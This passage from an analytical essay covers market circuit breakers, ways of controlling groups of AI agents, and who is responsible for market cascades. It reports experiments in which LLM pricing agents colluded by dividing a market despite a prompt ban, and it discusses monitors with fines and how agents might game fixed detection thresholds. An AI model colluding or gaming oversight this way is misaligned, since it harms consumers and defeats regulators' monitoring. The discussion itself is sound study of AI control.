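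Differences in the details of the rule could explain the two countries' different experiences. After the first Chinese halt, the index had to fall only two more percentage points to close the market for the day, compared with thirteen more under the US rule. A Chinese trader who wanted to sell that day therefore had much more reason to hurry when trading resumed than a US trader would have had. The US working group opposed lowering the first US trigger to 5%, citing earlier experience with triggers that were too low.

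Changing what triggers the halt might also help. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by volatility instead of the price level has a weaker magnet effect. In the simulations in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023), a halt and a limit on how far a price can move prevent falls about equally well when they have the same price range and duration. But the simulated traders never try to get out ahead of a halt, as real traders might, so we can learn little about the magnet effect from this result.

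The five-second halt during the 2010 flash crash had yet another design, and it came just before prices recovered. Whether halts work is therefore too broad a question. An exchange needs to know how its traders will behave when they see a particular halt coming, and it can't learn that from data collected before it announced the rule.

### Controlling groups of AI agents

Researchers who study AI agents disagree about the level at which to control them. *Agentic Microphysics* favours changing the rules of local interaction, such as which agents can contact one another, what each one sees, whether they take turns, and how much they remember. To find which rules to change, researchers would try to reproduce a problem, such as collusion, in a simulation. They would run agents under local rules that might cause it and vary the rules to see which changes prevent it. They would then compare the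 results with data from real systems.

The last step is essential. Simulating a cascade shows that certain rules are enough to produce one, but different rules might produce the same cascade in the real system. Limiting what agents see of one another could help if they all rush to one topic because they copy their neighbours, but it won't help if they do so because they received the same instruction.

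Other researchers propose controls modelled on markets and institutions. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes one such proposal, by Tomašev and colleagues, which would give agents unforgeable identities and keep tamper-resistant records of their actions. The paper also tests a smaller scheme of its own.

In their experiment, two AI firms repeatedly decided how much to make of each of two products. The more the firms made of a product in total, the lower its price. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but they could collude by dividing the market, so that each made mostly one product. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much more the firms specialised than they would under competition and how much one firm dominated each product.

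Each of three conditions had 90 runs. In one, the firms had no rules against collusion. In another, their prompts contained a written ban. In the third, software monitored the market's public data and responded to signs of collusion with warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and finally suspension.

| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
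| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average score, two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average score, two Grok-4 Fast firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |

The ban made little difference on average, and the GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. The enforced rules reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. (Pairing models from different companies made no clear difference, which fits the result for the smaller model in the pricing experiment.)

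Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the success of the enforced rules to incentives. A rule can deter collusion even if firms don't care about the rule itself, as long as the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty is at least as large as the extra profit. If collusion earns a firm an extra $300 and the chance of detection is 40%, the penalty has to be at least $750.

The experiment doesn't establish that explanation, however. In the enforced condition, the firms' prompts also contained a notice every round with each firm's status, its penalties and advice on how to recover, so the text changed along with the incentives. To separate the two, the researchers could send the same notices without collecting fines. Another concern is that the software looked for specialisation and market dominance, the same quantities that determined the collusion score, so firms that found another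 way to keep prices high might have scored well. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds.

Banning collusion in a prompt sometimes works. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5 mini agents to avoid collusion, the agents' prices went from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, close to the cost of production. That was an average of only five runs, but the effect is too large to ignore. The two studies used different markets and wording, and either difference might explain why their results conflict. Even if such prompts work, a firm has little reason to add an instruction that wipes out its profits, and a regulator would struggle to check that the instruction was there. These problems are a better argument for outside enforcement than the claim that prompts don't work.

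The disagreement about levels is smaller than it appears. *Agentic Microphysics* cites the collusion experiment as an example of the kind of intervention it recommends, and several people worked on both. The enforced rules also belong to both levels, because the software measures the state of the market and then fines a particular firm, which changes what that firm earns from its next decision. An engineer can build such a system without deciding whether to call it local or institutional.

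### Whether the metaphysics changes anything

A follower of Kim and an interventionist would fill in the table at the start of this section with the same numbers. The follower of Kim would say that stopping three programs in version A works because it removes three sales, and that "ending the stress" is just a name for doing that. The interventionist would say that stress is a cause of the next sales, and that stopping three programs is one way to intervene on it. Someone who thinks stress has powers beyond those of the sales would also expect the selling to end, unless those powers made some program depart from its code.

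An interventionist and someone who follows Kim might still differ about interventions nobody has tried. There are 56 ways to stop three of the eight programs. Suppose the exchange has tried ten of them and the selling ended every time, but nobody has read the code. The interventionist might infer that the regime is what matters and expect the other 46 to work. Someone who followed Kim in splitting stress into a separate property for each pattern would have less reason to generalise from one pattern to another.

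That caution would be wise in version B but a mistake in version A, and neither philosopher can tell from the ten trials which kind of market this is. Once they learn that the exchange sends every program the same number and no names, both can predict the remaining cases. So they disagree about how much to trust a pattern before anyone knows the mechanism, and a few more experiments would do more to settle this than further argument about causation. China's regulators faced a harder problem, because their rule gave traders a reason to change their behaviour. Nobody, interventionist or not, can assume that a relationship will survive such a change.

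### "The market did it"

A verdict about causation seems most likely to matter when we assign responsibility. Suppose a firm's program dumps its shares in a crash, and the firm says that the market made it sell. In version A this is true in one sense, because the program would have held if fewer than six programs had sold. But it excuses the firm only if the market's role as a cause rules out the firm's choice of rule as another cause. An interventionist has no reason to accept this, since the program would also have held if the firm had given it a different rule. In Dretske's terms, the stress was the triggering cause of the sale, and the firm's choice of rule was a structuring cause.

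Kim's argument doesn't help the firm either. If the sales and the software exclude a distinct market-level cause, the firm's own software is still among the real causes.

The eight firms whose programs sold first have a better defence. Each can say that its sale made no difference to the ten sales that followed. On List and Menzies's strict view, the stress caused those ten sales, but the particular trades that made it up did not. If a firm is responsible only for what its trades caused, nobody is responsible for the second wave of selling. A follower of Kim would say that the eight sales together caused it, so the firms could share responsibility. The two theories of causation can therefore lead to different judgements.

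This is a reason not to make responsibility depend on such a strict test. Woodward's view avoids the problem, since it allows both the trades and the stress to be causes. A regulator can also avoid it by giving each firm a duty that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as limiting how fast its program sells. Keppo and colleagues point out that competition authorities already judge firms by their conduct, because nobody can verify what executives were thinking when the firms' prices moved together.

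An exchange or regulator that can see all the rules may be better placed to prevent the second wave than any of the eight firms, because it is better able to notice the danger. Each firm knows its own rule but might not know that nine others chose the same threshold. Whoever designed the market also bears some responsibility for the outcome, even if the market as a whole caused it.

Calling the group a collective agent doesn't solve the problem. Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim that their test fully captures agency. Two pricing programs might pass it without forming anything that a court could fine, so the court would still have to fine the firms that run them.

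### What to monitor

Someone who thinks only components are real causes may want to record every trade, while someone who believes in market-level causes may watch only volatility. Recording every trade would be wasted effort in version A, and watching only the published number wouldn't be enough in version B.

A monitor also has to notice rule changes. If the owners in version A quietly lowered their thresholds from six to four, the count would look normal until four programs sold and the other six followed. The exchange could detect the change earlier if it kept a record of the thresholds. For pricing agents, Keppo and colleagues suggest that merger reviews should consider whether a deal would give competing programs the same objectives. That information about individual programs is useful because it helps reviewers understand the group.
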